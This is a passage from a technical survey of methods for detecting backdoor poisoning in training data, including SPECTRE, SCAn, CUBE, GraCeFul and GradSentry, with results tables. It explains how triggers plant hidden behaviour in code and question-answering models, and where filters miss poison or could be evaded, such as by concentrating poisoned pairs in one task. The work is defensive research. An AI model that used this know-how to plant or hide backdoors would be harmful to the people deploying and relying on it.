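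SPECTRE avoids this by estimating the clean cloud's mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ robustly. The estimator finds the quadratic function whose values on the data most exceed what a Gaussian would produce, discards the points responsible, and repeats until no large excess remains. Its guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the dimension, but in these tests each image had 4,096 activations and each class had only about 5,000 images. Hayase and colleagues therefore first project the activations onto their top k singular directions. No fixed k worked in every test. With k = 20, SPECTRE caught nothing in its worst case, while an automatic choice of k caught at least 87% of the poison in every case they compared.

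After projection, each activation becomes h̃ᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(hᵢ − μ̂). SPECTRE then scores it by

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)),

where Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened class, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) introduced this "quantum entropy" score in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. The name comes from a formula in physics, and the method involves no quantum computing. Q weights each direction according to how much its variance exceeds the clean value of 1. With α = 4, the setting in all of SPECTRE's tests, the most stretched direction has a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and a direction with variance 1 has a weight of 1.

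Setting α to 0 gives every direction equal weight, and an infinite α uses only the top direction, as Tran and colleagues do. Either extreme can leave poisoned images in the data. In an attack with 500 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, using only the top direction left 118 of them, because the poisoned images varied in many directions. In a weaker attack with 62 poisoned images, equal weights left 22. Setting α to 4 left none in the first attack and 5 in the second.

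The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image has one of three pixels altered, which spreads the signature over several directions. The attacker alters all three pixels at test time. The stripes are a faint pattern across the whole image. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, and the researchers ran the clustering method with knowledge of which of its two groups contained more poisoned images.

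| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success without removal | Caught by spectral signatures | Caught by k-means | Caught by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 62% | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Stripes | 500 | 98% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
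| Stripes | 125 | 91% | 0 | 16 | 123 |

Robust estimation accounts for much of the gain. In a separate comparison, SPECTRE caught 248 of 250 striped images, compared with 105 with ordinary whitening and 2 without whitening.

SPECTRE also reduces false alarms by selecting the most suspicious class and removing examples only from that class. It selected the right class for every attack that worked more than a third of the time. With 250 poisoned images, it would discard 375 images instead of 3,750. But the published version always selects a class, so it would remove images even from a clean dataset. The buyer also still has to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

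The results also depend on which classes the attacker uses. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of source and target class. SPECTRE caught at least 94% of the poison in every single-pixel test. But in the three-pixel tests with 125 poisoned images, there were three pairs for which it caught at most one poisoned image. In two of those three, the backdoor had worked more than half the time. The researchers suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined.

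A few missed examples matter more if the buyer keeps training the same model on new deliveries. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) studied models trained continually on updates from many devices, 3% of which were malicious. Over 12,000 rounds, the attack success rate approached 100% under every existing defence they tested, though it rose most slowly under SPECTRE.

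### SCAn: asking whether one group or two fits better

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes the variances from other classes instead. Its method, SCAn, is meant for backdoors that work only on one source class. To plant one, the attacker also puts the trigger on images from other classes and labels those correctly. The network then learns to react to the trigger only when the source class's features are also present, and the poisoned activations mix with the clean ones.

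SCAn assumes that an activation is the sum of a fixed vector for its class and a random variation that follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition the fixed part is the person, and the variation is the pose, the lighting or a smile. SCAn estimates the covariance S of this variation from a small set of trusted images. For each class it then fits two models, one with a single centre μ and one with two centres, μ₁ and μ₂. To fit the second, it divides the examples at random, computes the two centres, reassigns each example along the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) that best separates them, and repeats until the groups settle. The comparison between the models is

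J = Σ [(h − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ) − (h − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the examples in the class and μⱼ is the centre of the group that h belongs to. The factor S⁻¹ does the job of whitening here, since it measures distances in units of clean variation.

Two centres generally fit better than one, even in a clean class, so J means little by itself. SCAn compares it with the other classes:

J* = |J − median(J)| / (1.4826 × MAD(J)),

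where MAD is the median distance of the classes' J values from their median. A class counts as poisoned if J* exceeds e², about 7.39. Unlike spectral signatures, SCAn can therefore report that no class is poisoned. It does rely on most classes being clean. With trusted data amounting to 1% of the training set, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class.

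Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with source-specific backdoors on German road signs and 320 on CIFAR-10. At thresholds that caught 95% of the poisoned classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean road-sign classes and none of the clean CIFAR-10 classes, while activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% and 21.1%, respectively. SCAn could identify the target class using trusted data amounting to 0.3% of the dataset, and it still worked when up to 17% of the trusted images were poisoned.

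These are rates per class, not per example, and the attacks used many poisoned examples. The road-sign attack put 800 poisoned images into one class, and the 43 classes average about 900 images each. On CIFAR-10, poison made up a sixth of the target class. SCAn also failed in an independent test on very different data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied it to backdoors planted while a dataset was being compressed into a few synthetic images per class. Every poisoned class scored below the threshold, and the highest score was 7.08.

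### A delivery without classes

A buyer could run spectral signatures or SPECTRE on the labelled customer messages, as with activation clustering. SCAn would have too few classes for its comparison, since the median of two values gives little indication of which one is abnormal.

The buyer would again have to treat all of the coding assistant's pairs as one class. At 1% poison the lemma requires a gap of 24.5σ, and σ would be large because the clean pairs are so varied. Robust whitening can shrink that variation, but the estimator's guarantee assumes that the clean data form a single bell-shaped cloud, and real deliveries are less uniform. If 200 of the pairs were in Haskell and the rest in more common languages, those 200 would form a small group far from everything else, and SPECTRE might score them as highly as the poison. Early results on code models are also weak. *Detecting Stealthy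 Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports a best F1 score of 0.34 for spectral signatures when the poison had no explicit trigger.

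## Hidden-state clustering when the model writes free text

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both compare an example with others that carry the same label, which removes much of the natural variation from the comparison. The clean reviews in a "negative" class differ in many ways, but a trained classifier has to give them all the same label, so a group that still stands apart is worth inspecting. The coding assistant's pairs have no labels to group them by.

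If the buyer puts all the pairs in one class, the largest differences among their activations come from topic, length, language and style. The activations for a Portuguese request for a sorting function lie far from those for an English question about databases, whether or not either contains a trigger. The poisoned examples are also less uniform than in a classifier, where they all lead to one label, because each of the 300 pairs that mention the quarterly build can contain a differently written flaw.

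A classifier also has an obvious vector to examine, the one it uses to pick the label. A model that writes text computes a vector for every token at every layer. For a pair 300 tokens long, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B produce 9,600 vectors, and the trigger may leave a visible trace in only a few of them.

### The trojan5 model

A small experiment by Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) in *Watch the Weights* shows that other differences can easily hide a trigger. They examined "trojan5", a model that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that rewards the responses people prefer. The model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the trigger.

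Zhong and Raghunathan took 313 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless request with similar wording for each. They also made copies of the harmful requests with the trigger added. For every prompt, they recorded each layer's activations at the point where the model begins its answer and joined them into one vector. They then applied PCA to these vectors.

The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the analysis included all 313 of them, but not when it included only 10. The trigger had the same effect on the model both times, and only the number of triggered prompts changed. By the formula from the toy example for spectral signatures, ε(1 − ε)Δ², 313 triggered prompts out of 939 add 0.22Δ² to the variance, while 10 out of 636 add 0.015Δ², about a fourteenth as much. With so few triggered prompts, the first components reflect other differences among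 the prompts.

The researchers also tried directions chosen by meaning, such as the difference in activations between a request to say something cheerful and a request to curse. These directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A buyer who looked for "harmful" activations would therefore mostly find prompts about harmful subjects.

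This test ran prompts through a finished model and did not screen training data. The prompts were also much more alike than the pairs in a real delivery, which should have made the trigger easier to see. Zhong and Raghunathan propose a rival method based on weights, but they also cite independent evidence from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. On AxBench, PCA had an F1 score of 0.695 when half the examples contained the concept and 0.038 when 1% did.

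### Which activations to use

**Token.** A model like Llama processes text from left to right, so a trigger can affect only the activations at its own tokens and later ones. Averaging over all tokens avoids the need to pick a position, but it dilutes the trigger's effect. If the phrase shifts the activations of 5 tokens out of 300 by a distance Δ, the average moves by only Δ/60. Averaging also shrinks random differences between tokens, but it barely reduces a difference in topic, which runs through the whole text.

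Zhong and Raghunathan used activations from the end of the prompt, a natural choice because the model has read the whole request and is about to answer. But if the model puts a flaw halfway through a function, its activations may not look unusual before it starts writing. By the last token of the response, the model has processed both the trigger and the flaw, though its activation there may mostly reflect how the text ends.

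**Layer.** Early layers mostly reflect the words in the text, and later layers increasingly reflect what the model is about to write, so most methods use a late layer. Joining the hidden states from all layers, as in the trojan5 test, avoids having to choose one, but for Llama-3.1-8B it gives 131,072 numbers per example, more than four times the number of pairs in the delivery.

Some code models have an encoder that turns the input into vectors and a decoder that writes the output from them. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted spectral signatures to such models. They considered both the encoder's output and the "context vectors", which are weighted mixtures of the input's representations that the decoder receives at each step. Models like Llama have no separate encoder, so the choice is which tokens and layers to take hidden states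 from.

As with the 2018 methods, the buyer needs a model that has been fine-tuned on the suspect data, because the base model's activations can show only that a text is unusual.

The buyer can replace the missing labels with its own groups, for example by sorting the pairs by programming language and task. This removes some of the unwanted variation. If the poison is spread evenly, it still makes up 1% of each group, so a group of 1,000 pairs contains only 10 poisoned ones.

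### CUBE

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, proposed a clustering method for text called CUBE. They had noticed that the poisoned reviews in a sentiment dataset ended up in a cluster of their own when they plotted the last hidden states of a model trained on it. CUBE looks for such clusters and deletes them:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
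2. Record the last hidden state of every training example.
3. Reduce each vector to ten numbers with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
4. Group the points with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones.
5. For each label, keep the largest cluster and drop everything else.

Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN finds the number of clusters from the data. If negative reviews fall into three groups and the poison forms a fourth, HDBSCAN can find all four. CUBE then keeps only the largest cluster, so it discards two clean clusters along with the poison. It does not try to identify which of the smaller clusters are poisoned.

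The first tests used BERT, an early language model, as a classifier. With 10% of the 6,920 short film reviews in SST-2 poisoned, CUBE did nearly as well as perfect removal of the poisoned reviews would. The table gives the attack success rate after training on the filtered data.

| Trigger | No defence | After CUBE | After removing exactly the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
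| Added sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Writing style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Even perfect removal does not bring the attack success rate to zero, because adding a trigger or rewriting a review can change its meaning enough to mislead a clean model. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed above 90%. The four other defences look for suspicious words, and they left the attack success rate above 80% for both sentence-structure and writing-style triggers. CUBE's advantage on these triggers matters to a buyer because a competent attacker does not need to use a strange word.

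### CUBE on Llama-2-7B

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, applied CUBE to a model that writes answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, two with a passage to read (NQ and CoQA) and two without (WebQA and FreebaseQA), and poisoned 10% of the examples in each. The triggers were rare letter combinations such as "cf", the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", or a pair of ordinary words placed in different parts of the input. The poisoned response gave the normal answer and then invited the user to click a malicious link.

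CUBE caught every poisoned example in all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate fell to zero from between 82% and 99%. But its F1 scores ranged from 25% to 70%, because it also removed many clean examples. When 10% of the examples are poisoned and all of them are caught, the false alarm rate is (2/F1 − 2)/9. The table gives the range over the three triggers. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the expected text.

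| Dataset | F1 score | False alarm rate | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy with no defence | Accuracy after CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 40–50% | 22–33% | 29% | 46–48% | 38–39% |
| FreebaseQA | 36–39% | 35–39% | 55% | 62–63% | 59–60% |
| NQ | 25–70% | 10–66% | 60% | 72–74% | 65–73% |
| CoQA | 31–34% | 44–50% | 65% | 71–72% | 67–69% |

On WebQA, CUBE removed about half of the accuracy that the model had gained from fine-tuning.

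Wu and colleagues plotted the hidden states for FreebaseQA and found that the clean examples formed two clusters far apart, and so did the poisoned ones. Without labels, CUBE keeps only the largest cluster in the whole dataset. That cluster contained no poisoned examples, but it also left out much of the clean data, so detection was perfect while precision was poor. A gradient-based filter tested on the same data had F1 scores above 93%.

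The buyer could not have told from the silhouette score that the clustering had worked poorly. CUBE's clusters on FreebaseQA with the two-word trigger had a silhouette score of 0.65, among the highest in the tests, but an F1 score of only 36%. The best result, an F1 score of 70% on NQ, had a lower silhouette score of 0.57. A cluster of clean questions on one subject can be compact enough to score well.

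The perfect detection rate may not carry over to a real delivery. All the poisoned responses contained the same invitation to click a link, which a simple text search would have found, and this shared text may have made their hidden states more similar. The responses in the quarterly-build pairs share no text. Each of the four datasets also contains only one kind of task. If the coding assistant's pairs clustered by programming language and 40% of them were in Python, CUBE could keep the Python pairs, including any poisoned ones that clustered with them, and discard the other 60% of the delivery.

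Running CUBE separately on each task would reduce this waste, but a supplier could exploit this by concentrating the poisoned pairs in one task. Suppose that 400 pairs concern build scripts, including all 300 poisoned pairs. The poisoned pairs could then form the largest cluster in that group, and CUBE would keep them and delete the 100 clean pairs.

### Both 2018 methods on code completion

Code completion is closer to the buyer's problem than question answering. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked two models that complete Python code, one based on GPT-2 and the other on an older design called Pythia. Some of their poisoned files taught the models to suggest ECB, an encryption mode that leaks patterns in the data, and others an outdated version of SSL, a protocol for securing connections. The targeted version of each attack was meant to trigger the bad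 suggestion only in files from one chosen project, which the model could recognise by features such as its standard comments.

The researchers then ran activation clustering and spectral signatures on the models' last hidden states. They gave the defender a large advantage by letting it use the attacker's poisoned files to set up both methods.

| Model | Attack | Activation clustering: detected / false alarms | Spectral signatures: detected / false alarms |
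|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Encryption, all files | 86% / 81% | 80% / 83% |
| GPT-2 | SSL, all files | 75% / 45% | 43% / 49% |
| GPT-2 | Encryption, targeted | 92% / 41% | 83% / 90% |
| GPT-2 | SSL, targeted | 73% / 43% | 57% / 57% |
| Pythia | Encryption, all files | 100% / 88% | 39% / 55% |
| Pythia | SSL, all files | 100% / 34% | 98% / 21% |
| Pythia | Encryption, targeted | 100% / 55% | 42% / 50% |
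| Pythia | SSL, targeted | 100% / 45% | 100% / 18% |

Activation clustering always did better than chance, but it also flagged at least a third of the clean files every time. Spectral signatures worked fairly well for the SSL attacks on Pythia. In the other six tests they did no better than flagging files at random, evidently because the direction of greatest variation had little to do with the poison. In most of those six, they flagged clean files noticeably more often than poisoned ones.

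Clustering did no better in a recent test with much less poisoned data. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce, on 80,000 clean files and as few as 20 poisoned ones. Neither k-means nor spectral clustering (a different algorithm from spectral signatures) could separate the two in the model's representations. The researchers' own method missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, but it starts from a malicious completion that a user has reported, which a buyer screening a delivery before deployment doesn't have.

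### Using more singular vectors

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi changed spectral signatures so that the score uses several singular vectors instead of one. Their version can be written as

τᵢ = Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ ((hᵢ − h̄) · vⱼ)²,

where v₁ to v_k are the k directions of greatest variation. If length and topic take up the first few directions, the poison may still show in the eighth or the thirtieth. They found that ten or more directions worked better than one, and later studies of code models mostly copied k = 10.

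Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether this setting was a good one. The models had to summarise a Python function in one sentence, and the attack made them answer "This function is load from the disk safely." The fixed trigger was always the same piece of code that does nothing. The grammatical trigger was a random piece of such code each time. The adaptive trigger renamed variables in a way that depended on the surrounding code. Without a defence, each attack succeeded every time, even at a poison rate of 1%.

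The researchers tried seven values of k from 1 to 50, took representations from two code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, and removed either 10% or 15% of the data. They did not vary the layer. For every combination, they retrained a model on the remaining data and measured the attack success rate. At a 1% poison rate, both the usual setting and the best one reduced attack success to zero. Results at higher poison rates were mixed.

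| Trigger | Poison rate | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 42 percentage points, but only over the six scenarios in which they judged the usual setting suboptimal. Over all nine scenarios, the average is 28 points. They found the best setting by retraining with every option and seeing which one defeated the attack, but a buyer cannot do this without knowing the trigger.

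The best k depended on the poison rate. At 1%, settings with k of 10 or more left an average attack success rate of 11%, compared with 98% for k of 3 or less. This is probably because, by the variance formula, 1% poison adds about a ninth as much variance as 10% poison at the same distance, so its direction ranks lower. At 5% and 10%, small values of k did better by 6 and 2 points, which is within the margin of error. CodeBERT did better on the fixed and grammatical triggers and CodeT5 on the adaptive one, but these differences were also uncertain.

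The rarest poison was probably the easiest to remove because the method discarded so much data. When 1% of a dataset is poisoned, removing 10% of it can catch all the poison even if nine clean examples are discarded for every poisoned one. When 10% is poisoned, the same removal has to be almost free of clean examples to catch nearly all the poison. For the coding assistant, the good result at 1% would mean discarding 3,000 to 4,500 pairs to catch 300 poisoned ones.

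A high detection rate did not reliably stop the attack either. With the fixed trigger at 5% poison, the best setting that removed 15% of the data detected about 97% of the poisoned examples and left a dataset that was 99.83% clean, yet the backdoor still worked 28% of the time. Across all the tests, successful defence had a rank correlation of 0.31 with detection rate and 0.76 with the share of the remaining data that was clean. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned examples, since the attack's success then depends on how many the filter leaves behind.

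Le and colleagues also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at 1% poison. Raising k from 10 to 50 cut the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one, and made no difference for the fixed one. But for the grammatical and adaptive triggers, the share of poison in the remaining data was practically the same at both values of k, so the improvement may be due to chance.

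Length seems to have affected which examples the method missed. For the adaptive trigger, the poisoned functions it missed were longer on average than the ones it caught when the representations came from CodeBERT, and shorter when they came from CodeT5. An independent study, *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used backdoors as hidden marks of ownership in training data. In code summarisation with CodeT5, spectral signatures found the marked examples at roughly the rate expected by chance.

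A buyer using the method must choose k without knowing the poison rate. Le and colleagues suggest one sign that the rate is high. When 10% of both the training and test data were poisoned, CodeBERT's summaries scored about 26 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, compared with 17.7 for the original model. At 1%, the scores were between 17 and 20. A model that does much better on a held-out part of the supplier's data than on the buyer's own tests could therefore have learned a backdoor that is common in that data, though it could also just have learned the supplier's style.

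## Using each example's gradient instead of its activation

In Wu and colleagues' question-answering tests, CUBE lost much of the clean data because the hidden states of clean examples fell into two distant clusters. The researchers got much tidier clusters when they used per-example gradients instead. A hidden state reflects the text the model has read so far and gives little direct indication of whether the model expected the supplier's next token. A gradient reflects this more directly because it comes from the loss, which compares the model's predictions with the supplier's response.

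The buyer can also compute these gradients on the base model before any fine-tuning, whereas CUBE and the 2018 methods need a model that has already learned the backdoor.

### The gradient at the output layer

A language model's last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, give the gradient of the loss with respect to W as

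∇_W ℓ = Σₜ (pₜ − e_{yₜ}) hₜᵀ.

Here hₜ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token t, and pₜ lists the probabilities it assigns to every token in the vocabulary. The vector e_{yₜ} has a 1 for the token the supplier wrote and a 0 for every other token.

Each term is therefore the product of a hidden state and the model's prediction error. If the model gave the supplier's token a probability of 0.98, the error is −0.02 for that token and adds up to 0.02 over all the others, so the term is close to zero. If the probability was 0.01, those errors are −0.99 and 0.99, so the term is much larger. The gradient is a sum of activations in which the badly predicted tokens count most. Suppose a response names Paris as the capital of France and then adds an invitation to click a link. The model gave "Paris" a high probability, so most of the gradient comes from the invitation.

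This also limits what a base model's gradient can reveal. The base model has not learned to connect the trigger with anything, so a poisoned example stands out mainly by its response. In a trained classifier, the network's learned reaction to the trigger made poisoned examples detectable.

Influence functions also use per-example gradients, but they need a known bad output to start from. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions to find training examples that promote toxic text.

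### GraCeFul

In Llama-2-7B, W has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so one example's gradient contains 131 million numbers. Wu and colleagues' own method, GraCeFul, compresses it before clustering:

1. Compute the gradient of W for each training example separately.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform to it.
3. Keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 1/64 of the numbers.
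4. Reduce these to 32 numbers with PCA.
5. Split the examples into two groups by hierarchical clustering, comparing the directions of their vectors and ignoring their lengths.
6. Discard the smaller group.

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a list of numbers as a mixture of waves. For a list g₀ … g_{D−1}, the coefficient of wave k is proportional to

Σₙ gₙ cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2D).

When k is 0, every cosine equals 1, so the coefficient is proportional to the list's average. For the list 5, 5, 5, 5, this is the only nonzero coefficient. Coefficients at higher k measure faster alternation, so the list 5, −5, 5, −5 has its largest coefficient at k = 3.

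The use of frequencies is based on earlier work showing that networks learn simple, low-frequency mappings sooner. A backdoor sends many different inputs to one output, which is a simpler mapping than answering each question correctly. This argument assumes that the attacker plants a single output. It is also unclear what a low frequency means in this matrix, since neighbouring rows of W belong to tokens that merely have adjacent numbers in the vocabulary. The transform may mostly be a fixed way to compress the gradient. Wu and colleagues also reduced the attack success rate to zero with two other clustering algorithms, but they did not report a test without the transform.

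GraCeFul was tested on the same 12 combinations of dataset and trigger as CUBE, with 10% of the examples poisoned. It detected between 98.4% and 100% of the poisoned examples on FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA, and between 87% and 89% on WebQA. Its F1 scores are the highest possible at those detection rates, so it must have flagged no clean examples. The attack success rate fell to zero every time, even on WebQA, where about 40 of the 340 poisoned examples remained in the data. Accuracy on WebQA was 45–46% afterwards, compared with 38–39% after CUBE. Results on Vicuna-7B, another model of the same size, were nearly identical.

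GraCeFul can fail when it has few examples to cluster. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it in federated training, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The researchers divided WebQA among ten organisations, each of which screened its own 340 examples. GraCeFul's detection rate dropped to 47–79%, and the attack success rate after training was 22–92%. On one set it missed all the poison, and on another it flagged many clean examples. However, it still detected all the poison when the researchers split FreebaseQA into sets of 200. A buyer might sort a delivery by task before screening it because of CUBE's weaknesses, but the smaller sets would carry the same risk.

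### GradSentry

GradSentry gives each example a score that does not depend on the other examples. It takes the gradient of W, keeps the first eighth of its rows and columns, and computes the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. These measure how strongly the matrix extends along each of its main directions. The score is their normalised entropy:

qⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆),

H = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ / log 16.

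H is 0 when a single direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 when all 16 directions are equally strong. For example, a concentrated spectrum with singular values 12, 1, 1, 1 and 1, followed by eleven zeros, has one share of 0.75 and four of 0.0625. Its entropy is 0.909 in natural logarithms, and dividing by log 16 (2.773) gives H = 0.33. A spread spectrum with eight values of 2 and eight of 1 has eight shares of 1/12 and eight of 1/24, so its entropy is 2.716 and H = 0.98.

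Zhao, Xu and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher. GradSentry draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the peaks nearest to 0 and to 1. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, the threshold defaults to 0.7.

The main tests used the same four datasets, again with 10% poison, and added a fourth trigger, which rewrites the input in the style of the Bible. GradSentry detected every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. The table lists its F1 scores beside GraCeFul's detection rates in the same tests.

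| Dataset | Rare words | Added sentence | Words in two places | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA: GraCeFul, detection rate | 88.5% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| WebQA: GradSentry, F1 | 71.5% | 73.4% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| FreebaseQA: GraCeFul, detection rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FreebaseQA: GradSentry, F1 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| CoQA: GraCeFul, detection rate | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
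| CoQA: GradSentry, F1 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| NQ: GraCeFul, detection rate | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| NQ: GradSentry, F1 | 97.6% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 97.7% |

GraCeFul again flagged no clean examples, but it missed some of the poisoned ones. GradSentry caught all the poisoned examples, with some false alarms. Its F1 scores on WebQA correspond to a false alarm rate of 8–10%, compared with about 0.5% on NQ and at most 0.1% on the other two datasets. At a rate of 9%, the buyer of the 30,000 coding pairs would have about 2,700 clean pairs flagged along with the 300 poisoned ones.

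Zhao, Xu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 1% to 90%. GradSentry detected all the poison at every rate. Its average F1 score was 82% at rates up to 5% and 99% at rates above 50%. GraCeFul and CUBE had average F1 scores of 50% or less once most of the data was poisoned, because both treat the largest group as clean. A supplier is unlikely to poison most of a delivery, but a buyer who screened each worker's output separately could come across a batch that was mostly poisoned.

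The researchers report the same detection results for full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training only small added matrices. The F1 scores agree to the last decimal, as one would expect if GradSentry computed them before training began. The match confirms that the buyer's training method doesn't affect the results, but it isn't further evidence that detection works.

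### Which layer's gradient to use

Both methods work best close to the output. On FreebaseQA, GradSentry's F1 score was 99.8% with the gradient of W and up to 99.5% with matrices in the last of the model's 32 layers. With most matrices in the middle layers, it was between 18% and 20%, about what a filter would score by flagging every example when a tenth are poisoned (18.2%). The middle-layer gradients often still contained information that could distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. One middle-layer matrix reached 95% with the best possible threshold, but choosing that threshold requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

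GraCeFul worked equally well with a LoRA matrix in the last layer. When Wu and colleagues used the corresponding matrix in the first layer, however, attack success stayed between 60% and 99%. GradSentry did badly with LoRA matrices at any depth. The tested matrices had rank 4, so their gradients had at most four nonzero singular values, and entropy could vary only a little.

Late layers do best, which is not surprising because the planted behaviour in all these tests was a change to the output. This also fits the point that the base model's gradient mostly reveals an unusual response.

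### How much the planted sentence explains

The tests by Wu and colleagues and by Zhao, Xu and colleagues are narrow. They all use short factual questions, an inserted or stylistic trigger, and the same invitation to click a link after every poisoned answer.

The clean answers in the four datasets average about five tokens, and the invitation adds roughly a dozen more. This difference in length alone could account for much of GradSentry's success. Each term in the gradient formula is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which gives a matrix with one nonzero singular value, so a sum over T tokens has at most T nonzero singular values. With five, H cannot exceed log 5 / log 16, or 0.58. H can exceed 0.75 only if there are at least nine, and the best thresholds on FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ were all between 0.749 and 0.759. If the loss counts only the response tokens, as is common in fine-tuning,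 a typical clean answer in these datasets is too short to be flagged.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues argue instead that a poisoned example's gradient spreads over more directions because the example has to preserve normal behaviour and also teach the link between trigger and response. Their results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The false alarms on WebQA are compatible with an effect of length, because the training prompt calls for a list of every correct answer, so a question with many correct answers has a long clean response. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would add an equally long harmless sentence to some clean examples and check whether GradSentry flags them.

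The invitation could help GraCeFul in another way. The same dozen tokens appear in every poisoned response, so they add similar terms to every poisoned gradient. The gradients then point in similar directions, and GraCeFul clusters gradients by direction.

The adaptive test in *GradSentry* leaves this question open too. Zhao, Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the algorithm and tries to make poisoned gradients look normal. The attacker puts extra sentences about answering carefully before the question, and builds the response from the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer followed by the usual invitation. GradSentry still detected every poisoned example on all four datasets, with F1 scores of 72–73% on WebQA and 98–100% on the other three. But the attacker never shortens or rewords the invitation. The ordinary attack includes the whole correct answer, so the adaptive version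 has less normal text in its response.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues write that the invitation dominates the spectrum of the gradient. They also describe a stronger attack that they did not try, in which the attacker searches for the lowest-entropy poisoned examples that still install the backdoor. They limit their claim of robustness accordingly. The search would be hard because text changes in whole words and the attacker would have to work backwards through each example's gradient. A supplier might not need the search if a malicious response of five tokens escaped detection without it.

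### RFTC: clustering the responses as text

A buyer may not need gradients if the planted sentence is enough to identify the poisoned examples. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes RFTC, a two-stage method that examines only the text of the responses. A different group developed activation clustering.

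The first compares each response with the answer of a small reference model, such as a 78-million-parameter translation model. RFTC splits the response into sentences and measures the percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences that appear in the reference answer. If any sentence scores below 10%, RFTC marks the example as suspicious. A planted sentence at the end of a good translation shares almost nothing with the reference translation, so this check flags nearly all the poisoned examples, along with 11–15% of the clean examples in the translation tests.

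The second stage turns the suspicious responses into TF-IDF vectors, which give high weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. K-means then groups the vectors into up to ten clusters. Clean responses cover different topics, so they form a loose cluster, while responses that share a planted sentence form tight ones. RFTC keeps the cluster whose vectors are farthest from its centre on average and discards the rest.

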